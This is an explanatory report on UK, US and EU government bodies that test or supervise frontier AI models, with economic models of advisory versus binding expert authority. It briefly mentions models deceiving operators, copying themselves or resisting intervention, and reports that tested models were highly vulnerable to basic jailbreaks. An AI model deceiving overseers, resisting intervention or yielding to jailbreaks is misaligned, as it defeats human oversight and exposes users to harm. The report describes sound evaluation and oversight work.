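# Advisory and binding powers over frontier AI: the UK and US testing institutes and the EU AI Office

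## The three bodies and two kinds of power

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or the US center). Both test models that developers agree to share, and both tell their governments what they find, but neither can order a developer to do anything. The European AI Office, by contrast, supervises developers under the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers, inspect their models, order changes and impose fines.

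### Frontier models and evaluations

A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing code to answering chemistry questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the term similarly. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as marking exams or sorting job applicants' CVs, and two lower levels with lighter duties or none. A general-purpose model could be used at any of these levels and doesn't fit neatly into one, and the Act has a separate chapter for such models.

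"Frontier model" is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 would be unremarkable today. Because the frontier moves, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, set no technical threshold and directed the institute toward "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments". The nearest term in EU law is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

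An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Suppose the worry is that a model could help someone break into a company's network. Testers build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a hacker would have, let it try many times and record how far it gets. To test safeguards they play the attacker themselves, and try to get the model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The founding paper listed four areas for early work:

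- misuse, including cybercrime, biology and chemistry
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the security of the system and its safeguards
- loss of control, meaning that a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists attempts to intervene

A model that breaks into the practice network plainly has the skill, but testers learn less from a failure, because another team with better prompts or tools might succeed with the same model. A 2023 UK government paper warned that evaluators can underestimate a system, and that evaluations may not establish the limits of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work. For the same reason, the institute would not declare any system "safe".

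Someone has to judge from incomplete evidence how worried a government should be. Ministers cannot do this alone, and the relevant knowledge is spread across three groups.

A developer's own staff know the most about its model because they trained it and can test it before anyone else, but they also work for the firm that wants to sell it. In 2023, according to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and outsiders could not verify the results.

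Government testers can draw on knowledge that companies lack. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and some of that information is secret. The founding paper concluded that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security. That may be too strong, since a company can hire people with the right background, but it cannot read a government's intelligence files.

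Scientists at universities and nonprofits don't sell AI products or answer to ministers, but many depend on grants, sometimes from the same governments. The AI Security Institute, for example, has more than £15 million to give to external research. These scientists also tend to have the least access to unreleased models.

### How the three bodies came about

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce that began work that April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to its founding paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not determine government regulation,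 and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute now describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. Responsibility for the institute then passed to the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The move brought it closer to the prime minister but gave it no new powers over companies. The OECD's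 register of national AI policies lists the institute as an advisory body.

The US center also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The center has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British and American bodies thus dropped "Safety" from their names within four months of each other.

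The second change followed Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the center's present name by 12 October, so the renaming most likely happened between those dates.

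The center's new name can mislead, because its work did not narrow to superhuman machines when the name changed. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The executive order uses the term for anything that already met the legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Wiley reads the order as changing the vocabulary but not the scope of federal law.

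NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's work. The center is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Testers need an agreement with the developer only when the company keeps the model on its own servers or has not released it yet.

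The center's tasks also include representing US interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The British founding paper lists no similar task. The same small body therefore looks for dangers in American models and argues against foreign rules that might restrict them. These tasks can coexist, but readers of its findings would want to know about both.

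As of June 2026 the center had no statute of its own, so an administration could rename or redirect it by announcement. That month a US House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A year earlier Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had welcomed the center's new focus and said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority. The center's staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

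The AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The Commission created it within its digital policy department by a decision of 24 January 2024, and its name has not changed since. It is meant to build up the EU's own expertise in AI and help implement the AI Act, and has also been responsible from the start for encouraging AI research and use in Europe. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Commission cannot change those rules alone, because amending the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments.

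The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects its members for their current scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk. The Commission then decides how to respond.

### Power over developers and authority over the decision

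"Advisory" and "binding" can each refer to two different relationships. People often call the British and American design advisory and the European one binding, but that comparison goes wrong if it confuses the two relationships.

*Power over developers* is a public body's legal ability to make a company hand over information, grant access to a model or change its conduct. *Authority over the decision* is the degree to which an expert's judgment settles what the government does. A body may have either without the other. Suppose a law barred ministries from buying an AI model until government testers had approved it. The testers' verdict would settle the purchase, but no company would have to show them anything, and a company that did not want government contracts could ignore them. Now suppose a ministry could search any developer's premises. It would have a great deal of power over developers,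 but its scientists would have no authority over the decision if it heard their advice and then did what it had already planned.

The four bodies fall into place as follows, going by their formal powers.

| | Experts advise, and others decide | Experts' judgment settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Can compel developers** | AI Office | None of the four |
| **Cannot compel developers** | UK institute, US center, EU scientific panel | None of the four |

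The EU has much stronger powers over AI companies than Britain or the United States, but it has not given experts the final decision. The panel's scientists can warn and advise the Commission, which may disagree with them.

The AI Office is the hardest to classify. Its technical staff are experts too, but they work inside the institution that decides, so their views reach decision-makers more directly than a British tester's. The powers legally belong to the Commission, a political body whose members answer to the European Parliament. An AI Office specialist who thinks a model is too dangerous to stay on the market has to persuade the Commission, much as a specialist at the UK institute has to persuade a minister. But the UK institute has no powers that the minister could use to order the developer to withdraw the model.

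The table shows legal powers, but practice can differ from law, and authority in particular is a matter of degree. If commissioners approved whatever the AI Office's technical staff proposed, those staff would have authority that the Act does not give them. A body can also influence companies without legal power. The AI Security Institute says that working closely with AI companies lets it support their safety decisions, and a developer may well fix a fault because a government tester found it. But the developer may also refuse to fix it, or stop sharing its models.

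Both relationships affect how useful expert judgment is. Power over developers affects what the experts get to see, and authority over the decision affects what happens once they have reached a view. More of one does not make up for a lack of the other, because a panel with the final word would still decide badly if it knew only what companies chose to tell it. More of either is also not always better. A developer that faces fines may share less than one that is talking to a friendly research body, and a government that commits itself to following its experts must follow them even when they are mistaken or acting in their own interests.

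The question is which design makes better use of what developers' staff, government testers and outside scientists know about AI risk. British and American testers see what developers agree to show them, while the European Commission can compel developers. British and American politicians may accept or reject the advice they receive, and so may the Commission.

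## Asking an expert or letting the expert decide: the theory

When a government is free to reject its experts' advice, an expert who expects it to discount her warnings has a reason to exaggerate them, and the more she exaggerates, the less the government learns from her. Since the early 1980s, economists have used small mathematical models to work out when a boss would do better to let the expert decide. The models are about bosses and subordinates in general, but they are easy to restate for a government facing a new AI model.

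### What an adviser can credibly say

Suppose a government has to decide how strictly to treat an AI model. The model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Strictness is measured on the same scale, and the government wants it to match the danger, because too much strictness keeps useful products off the market and too little leaves people exposed to harm. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the two, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1.

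The government doesn't know how great the danger is. With nobody to ask, its best choice is 0.5, the average, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

An expert does know the danger, but she would want strictness to be higher than the government would by an amount b, which is her bias. The bias doesn't imply dishonesty, since she may care more about accidents than about lost sales. If b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the government would want strictness of 0.5 and she would want 0.6. The government knows b, but she can't prove what she has found, and the two deal with each other only once.

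If the government believed whatever number the expert gave, she would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. If it subtracted 0.1 from every report, she would add 0.2, and a larger correction would only lead her to exaggerate more. So the government can't rely on exact reports, even though the two sides disagree by only 0.1.

The expert can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that she in effect reports only which of several intervals the danger lies in. With b = 0.1 there are two intervals, and she can credibly say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The government responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

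She tells the truth because she can bring about only two levels of strictness, 0.15 and 0.65, and the true report leads to the one closer to what she wants. If the danger is 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she says "below 0.3". If the danger is 0.5, she wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "above 0.3". If the danger is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two levels, and she doesn't mind which she gets. She can no longer exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would lead to more strictness than even she wants. Neither side can gain by behaving differently, which is what economists mean by an equilibrium.

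A finer report would again tempt the expert to exaggerate. Suppose the government split "above 0.3" at 0.6 and responded to the three possible reports with 0.15, 0.45 and 0.80. An expert who found a danger of 0.55 would want a response of 0.65. A truthful report would get her 0.45, which is 0.20 too low, while claiming "above 0.6" would get her 0.80, which is only 0.15 too high. She would therefore exaggerate, and the government, expecting this, could no longer take "above 0.6" at face value.

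For the expert to be indifferent at each boundary, every interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1 the difference is 0.4, so two intervals with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale, which has length 1. Three can't fit, because the upper two alone would take up more than 1.2. With b = 0.05 three fit, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If b is 0.25 or more, her advice carries no information, because a second interval would have to be wider than the whole scale.

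Because of this widening, an expert known for caution is more informative when she reassures than when she warns. A report that the danger is below 0.3 narrows it to 30% of the scale, while a report that it is above 0.3 leaves the other 70% open.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give a formula for the government's expected loss with N intervals: 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss if the intervals were equal, and the second is the loss added because they are unequal. With two intervals and b = 0.1, the government's loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if it had no adviser. The expert is also worse off because she lacks credibility. Her expected loss is 0.0408, but it would be 0.0100 if she could bind herself to tell the exact truth.

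The formula describes the most informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the government ignores the expert and the expert, knowing this, says nothing useful. The underlying theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof.

### Handing over the decision

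If the expert sets strictness herself, she chooses the danger plus b, even if that takes her above 1. The policy then rises one-for-one with the danger but is always too strict by b, so the government's loss is b². With b = 0.1, that is 0.0100, about a third of the loss under advice.

The government can do better still by limiting her choices. Bengt Holmström began the study of such limits with *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984, in which the boss fixes a set of permitted actions and the expert picks from it. In this example the best limit is a cap at 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the expert can choose any strictness up to 0.9. She hits the cap when the danger is above 0.8, and the danger in those cases averages 0.9, so the cap is right on average. The loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³.

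The table gives the government's expected loss under each arrangement. Ignoring the expert would cost 0.0833 in every row.

| Bias b | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that in general delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the boss's uncertainty. The result is stronger in this example, where full delegation is better whenever advice carries any information. Full delegation becomes worse than ignoring the expert only above a bias of about 0.289, by which point her advice is already useless. Capped delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5, where the cap equals the 0.5 that the government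 would have chosen on its own.

This is because a small disagreement worsens an expert's advice much more than it worsens the expert's decision. When the disagreement, b, falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the loss under delegation drops to a quarter, but the loss under advice only about halves.

All this depends on the government keeping its commitment not to overrule the expert, even when it would rather change the decision. If the expert sets strictness at 0.6, the government can work out that the danger is 0.5 and would then prefer to cut strictness to 0.5. An expert who expects the cut will stop choosing 0.6, and the two are back in the advice game.

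A right of veto weakens that commitment. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A cap is also a form of control, but it can help because the expert knows it beforehand and has complete freedom beneath it. With a veto, she has to consider what the boss will accept, so her proposals follow the danger less closely.

### Formal and real authority

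Real organisations do not quite fit the two assumptions made so far, that the government knows only what the expert tells it and that the law settles who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A country's president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a small number of its decisions.

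In their explanation, real authority comes from having information. A minister and a testing institute can each put effort into finding out which of several policies is best, and more effort makes success more likely. An institute that succeeds recommends the policy it likes best. If the minister has also learned the answer, he can overrule the institute and choose his own favourite. If he hasn't, he approves the institute's proposal, provided that the institute's favourite is still better for him on average than doing nothing. In that case the institute has real authority without formal authority.

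In an invented example, the minister's favourite policy is worth 1 to him, the institute's favourite is worth 0.7 to him on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The minister finds the answer with probability 0.2 and the institute with probability 0.6. If the minister keeps formal authority, he can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.54. If he gives it up and everyone works as hard as before, he can expect 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.50. Formal authority adds little here because it matters only when both sides know the answer.

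But handing over the decision would change how hard each of them works. An institute that the minister can overrule will sometimes have done its research for nothing, so it does less. If it makes the decision itself, it has more reason to investigate, while the minister has less. If its chance of success rises to 0.75 and his falls to 0.15, his expected payoff is 0.56, slightly more than when he was in charge. Aghion and Tirole call this the trade-off between initiative and loss of control. They conclude that a boss should hand over decisions that matter relatively little to him, that he trusts the subordinate to make, and in which he has little expertise of his own. Most ministers have little expertise in AI risk, but decisions about it are hardly unimportant to them.

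Subordinates can also gain real authority without a change in the law. A boss with too many subordinates can't look into each one's proposals, and is more likely to approve a proposal with little or no checking when the decision will soon lose its value. A boss may also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, so that subordinates keep working on the rest. An institute that can only advise might therefore settle most questions in practice if its minister is busy and a developer plans to release a model next week.

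Formal authority also affects how much the subordinate tells the boss. In the same model, the subordinate may hold information that would help the boss investigate. If their aims are far apart and the boss can overrule him, the subordinate withholds it, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. If their aims are close and passing on the information takes some effort, the subordinate may share more with a boss who keeps formal authority than with one who has delegated it to him.

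### Laboratory tests

In these models, people calculate well and care only about the outcome. Experimenters have tested both assumptions with volunteers playing for money.

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had an uninformed player, the boss, choose between delegating a decision to an informed player and keeping it and hearing that player's advice first. In one game, delegating was worse for the boss than keeping the decision and learning nothing from the advice. Bosses almost always kept the decision, and the informed players told them the truth. In the other game, the theory predicted that advice would be useless, and delegating was the better choice. Significantly more bosses delegated than asked for advice, but a sizeable minority kept the decision, and some informed players gave them useful information anyway. Lai and Lim attribute this reluctance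 to delegate to bosses correctly expecting their partners to be less calculating than the theory assumes.

The players in that experiment already knew the facts. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), players had to work for information, as in the model of Aghion and Tirole. The study had 504 participants in 17 sessions, most of them students in Zurich. Each pair, a principal and an agent, saw 36 cards. One lay face up and was worth 10 points to each player. The other 35 lay face down and included one favourite for each player, while the remaining 33 were worth nothing. A player's own favourite was worth 40 points to them, and the other player's favourite was worth 20 or 35, depending on the version of the game. The principal first decided whether to give the agent, irrevocably, the right to pick the card. Each player then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was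 their percentage chance of seeing what all the cards were worth. Higher effort cost more.

When the agent's favourite was worth only 20 to the principal, keeping control was the better choice, with expected earnings of 20.1 points against about 17 from delegating. When it was worth 35, delegating was better, in theory raising the principal's earnings from 23.3 points to 24.0 in one version and to 25.6 in another. Yet principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where delegating was better. Although the theoretical gain in the first version was small enough to overlook, Fehr and colleagues report that the actual gain was large. Most principals should also have delegated by their own estimates of the agent's effort, so they were not underestimating the agents.

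Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, found the right card and then watched the agent choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing, although both groups had earned the same from the card. Principals also delegated more often in a version of the experiment in which they could never be overruled.

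The subordinates' behaviour is relevant to advisory bodies. Depending on the version of the experiment, 30% to 50% of them chose zero effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and was nearly always worthwhile. Those in control worked harder than the theory predicted. Authority therefore affected effort more than it did in the model, at least among students choosing cards. Scientists who join a government institute because they worry about AI may be less easily discouraged.

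Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added a cap, which neither of the other experiments had. Their 466 participants played managers, who chose one of three projects, and workers, who knew which project was best for each of them. A manager could ask for advice or delegate, and could cap the worker's choice by ruling out projects before delegating. In three of four possible situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests clashed. The experimenters set the chance that interests agreed at 75%, 60% or 40%.

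Managers delegated in 37%, 35% and 29% of cases respectively, with no statistically significant trend. The amount of freedom they gave changed more clearly. In rounds where all of them had to delegate, they permitted an average of 2.6 projects when interests agreed 75% of the time, and 1.7 when interests agreed 40% of the time. In later rounds, some managers had to choose between asking for advice and delegating without restrictions, and the share who delegated fell to 15% or less. Apparently, many people who won't hand over a decision completely will hand it over within limits.

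Workers mostly told the truth when their interests agreed with the managers', and almost always hid any conflict. That was enough honesty for managers to do about as well by taking advice and keeping the decision as by delegating it, and significantly better when interests agreed 60% of the time. When they agreed only 40% of the time, managers would have earned more by ignoring the workers.

### Relaxing the assumptions

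The worked example assumed one expert who already knows the answer but cannot prove it, has no reputation to protect, and has a bias that the government knows. None of these assumptions fits AI policy very well, and the case for delegation is sensitive to them.

A government with two advisers can compare what they say. Suppose one adviser wants strictness higher than the government does by b, and the other wants it lower by b. For biases below 0.25, Battaglini and colleagues give the government's loss in one equilibrium as 16b³/3. With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.0053, lower than the 0.0087 from capped delegation to a single expert. With b = 0.2 it is 0.0427, which is lower than with one adviser but higher than with capped delegation. Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias can thus serve the government better than delegating the decision, as long as neither adviser's preferences are too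 far from the government's.

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that when there is more than one question to settle, several advisers can typically reveal everything they know, however large the conflict of interest. Imagine that a government needs to know how dangerous a model is for hacking and for biology. A biologist wants stricter rules on biology than the government does but agrees with it about hacking, and a security specialist has the reverse preferences. If both know both dangers, the government can ask the biologist about hacking and the security specialist about biology, because neither has a reason to lie about that subject. The working-paper version gives a sufficient condition for full revelation when reports are simultaneous and losses are squared, which amounts to the advisers' biases pointing in different directions.

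Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, confirmed in the laboratory that two advisers can provide more information than one. How much more depended partly on whether an adviser's interests matched the listener's on the question at hand. The difficulty outside the laboratory is that people tend to care most about the risks they study, so the biologist with no stake in hacking probably doesn't know much about it either.

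The case for asking is also stronger when the expert can prove her findings. She may still withhold some of them, but she can't invent others, and the government may draw conclusions from what she leaves out. Even an expert who can't prove her findings may find lying unpleasant or be harmed by it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) showed that such deterrents can make advice more informative, which narrows the advantage of delegation. A scientist whose colleagues would notice a false statement has more to lose by lying than the anonymous expert in the example.

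If an expert advises the same government repeatedly, exaggerating now may reduce her influence later. This deters exaggeration best when it soon becomes clear who was right. With rare disasters it often stays unclear, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a danger of 0.2 and one of 0.6. Concern for her reputation can also distort the expert's advice. In *Sources of authority*, Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite study the trade-off between making good recommendations and making ones that people will follow. An institute might leave out a measure it believes in because it expects the minister to refuse it, and a refusal would make its next recommendation easier to reject.

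When the expert still has to gather information, that can favour either letting her decide or only asking her advice. Holmström's framework takes her knowledge as given. In Aghion and Tirole's model, authority makes her investigate more, which favours letting her decide. Deimen and Szalay (2017) look instead at what she chooses to learn. An expert who decides will learn whatever helps her pick her own favourite action. If she only advises, the government discounts that kind of information, so to have any influence she may study matters that are equally useful to both of them. When she does, asking her is better than letting her decide. An AI institute with the final word might concentrate on the risks that interest its staff, while one that has to persuade ministers would also need to study the risks that worry ministers.

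A government that doesn't know the expert's bias may set the wrong limit. A cap of 0.9 suits an expert with b = 0.1. If her bias is actually 0.3, the loss under that cap is 0.0633, which is still better than ignoring her. If she instead wants strictness 0.3 lower than the government does, the cap never binds and the loss is 0.0900, which is worse than ignoring her. Advice can also become more informative when the government is unsure of the expert's bias, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that either advice or delegation can then be better.

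### Applying the theory to AI institutes

Most of the theory is about who should decide when the expert has already seen the evidence. An institute without power over developers can't be sure of seeing it. To include this in the example, suppose the experts' best estimate of the danger is still equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, but the true danger differs from it by an unpredictable amount. This adds the average squared error to the loss, whether the experts advise or decide. With b = 0.1, moving from advice to capped delegation reduces the loss by 0.0221. A typical error of about 0.15 in the experts' estimate would increase it by about as much. If better access to models could remove an error of that size, it would help the government about as much as that change in who decides.

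Developers are experts too, and they probably lean towards less strictness. Where testing is voluntary and no other rule applies, a developer decides for itself whether to release a model, which is full delegation in the terms of the example. The useful limit on this bias is a floor, meaning a minimum level of strictness that the developer is free to exceed. The arithmetic is the same as for the cap, but a government can limit its own institute by issuing instructions, whereas a floor on developers works only if someone has the power to enforce it.

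Many decisions about AI models are also yes-or-no questions, and for these, advice and delegation can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the government wants to block any model with a danger above 0.5, and the expert, with b = 0.1, would block any above 0.4. When she recommends blocking, the government knows only that the danger lies between 0.4 and 1. The average is 0.7, which is above 0.5, so the government blocks the model, as she would have done herself. Formal authority matters only when the government would otherwise reject her recommendation, as it might if it thought her far more cautious than itself.

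The squared loss is another simplification, because it makes excessive strictness exactly as bad as an equal amount of laxity. Someone who thinks that a lax decision could lead to mass deaths would reject this and set the cap higher than 1 − b, or drop it, because the cap restrains the expert when the danger is greatest. Someone who worries more about ministries blocking useful technology would set it lower, and the mathematics can accommodate either view without showing which is right.

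There is also no obvious way to measure b for a real institute. Its staff and ministers could each state what they would do at each level of danger, but both would have reasons to distort their answers. And in a democracy, voters can remove a minister who gets the decision wrong. This is a reason to keep the decision with ministers, but the government's loss does not include it.

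## Voluntary access in the UK and the US

How much British and American testers learn about an unreleased model depends on several separate permissions, and parties other than the developer can also withhold one.

### A voluntary test from start to finish

A test begins with an agreement between the government and the company, which either side can decline to sign. The UK government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in February 2025, and another with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that July. Neither is legally binding. The US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with the same two companies in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, the institute's successor has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

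The developer then chooses which version of the model to supply. If the ordinary version refuses to attack a practice network, testers need a version without safeguards to find out whether the model could have broken in. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announces the center's newest agreements, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. They therefore don't always do so, and the center has no power to require it. Testers also need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards hold. The developer may also keep training the model after handing it over, in which case the public gets a slightly different model from the one tested.

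The developer also decides how long the testers have to look for better prompts and tools. The length of testing was a subject of bargaining in Washington in the spring of 2026. A rejected draft of an executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order the president signed allows 30 days.

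During testing, the government has more control because it chooses the tasks. Under the American agreements, evaluators from across government may take part and can work in classified environments. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the center convenes from several agencies. But if the model stays on the company's servers, the company can cut off access partway through.

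The testers report to the developer and to their own government, neither of which has to act on the findings. NIST describes the US agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". The testers work for the government, so a developer can't easily keep a bad result from it, but confidentiality terms may restrict who else in government learns of the result.

The institutes publish their results last, if at all. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models under code names, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. That November the British and American institutes published a joint report that named the model tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published another on OpenAI's o1. They had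 tested both models before release.

The US center has also published critical assessments of downloadable Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement. It found that DeepSeek's model fell short in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Readers who rely on the center's publications might therefore learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

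### The British record

The British institute had trouble getting access from the start. In April 2024, five months after its launch, Politico reported that most of the large developers had not let it test their models before release. The joint tests later that year improved access but did not make pre-release access standard. In August 2025, Time reported that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

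By the spring of 2026 ministers were defending the voluntary arrangement. In a written answer of 5 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute worked with companies to assess and manage risks, and with the national security community. In a House of Commons exchange on 20 May, reported by Westminster Brief, an MP asked him whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, that the government had taken new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and that the institute had put Britain at the international frontier. He added that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their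 models, including Anthropic over Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan answered that some of those cases were illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

His defence is that the law deals with what people do with a released model, while the institute finds out what the model can do. This division is coherent and answers Dodds reasonably well, since a test of hacking skills would not prevent indecent images. But it depends on companies continuing to share their models. "Engaged with" is also vague and could mean anything from weeks of testing to a meeting.

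Less than four months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This was the second such case for Anthropic in a month.

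The two companies may not have been free to choose. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, blocking foreign access. Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption, and Washington answered "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that block was already in force in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were following their own government's wishes when they left the British institute out.

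A foreign government can therefore also refuse access, and no British law would change that. Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. But if the US government forbade an American company to comply, the company would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's law.

When a company won't show its model to testers, a government has some reason to suspect that the model would do badly, but it has much less reason if the company was not allowed to show the model.

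### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026 the US center, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brought the total to five companies. Meta and Nvidia were not among them, although *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, lists both as frontier model developers. Trade groups liked that the agreements were voluntary. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance told Nextgov/FCW that the center was "the right institutional home within government" for this work.

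The center said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies hand over unreleased models, but weaker evidence about how well the system works. The total includes tests of models already on the market, and the center did not say how many evaluations came before release or whether any of them delayed or changed a release.

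### Executive Order 14409

The agreements say little about which models a company should submit. A month later the White House addressed that question for one type of danger. Officials had drafted an executive order after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, because the model's hacking ability alarmed them. President Trump withdrew an early version over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

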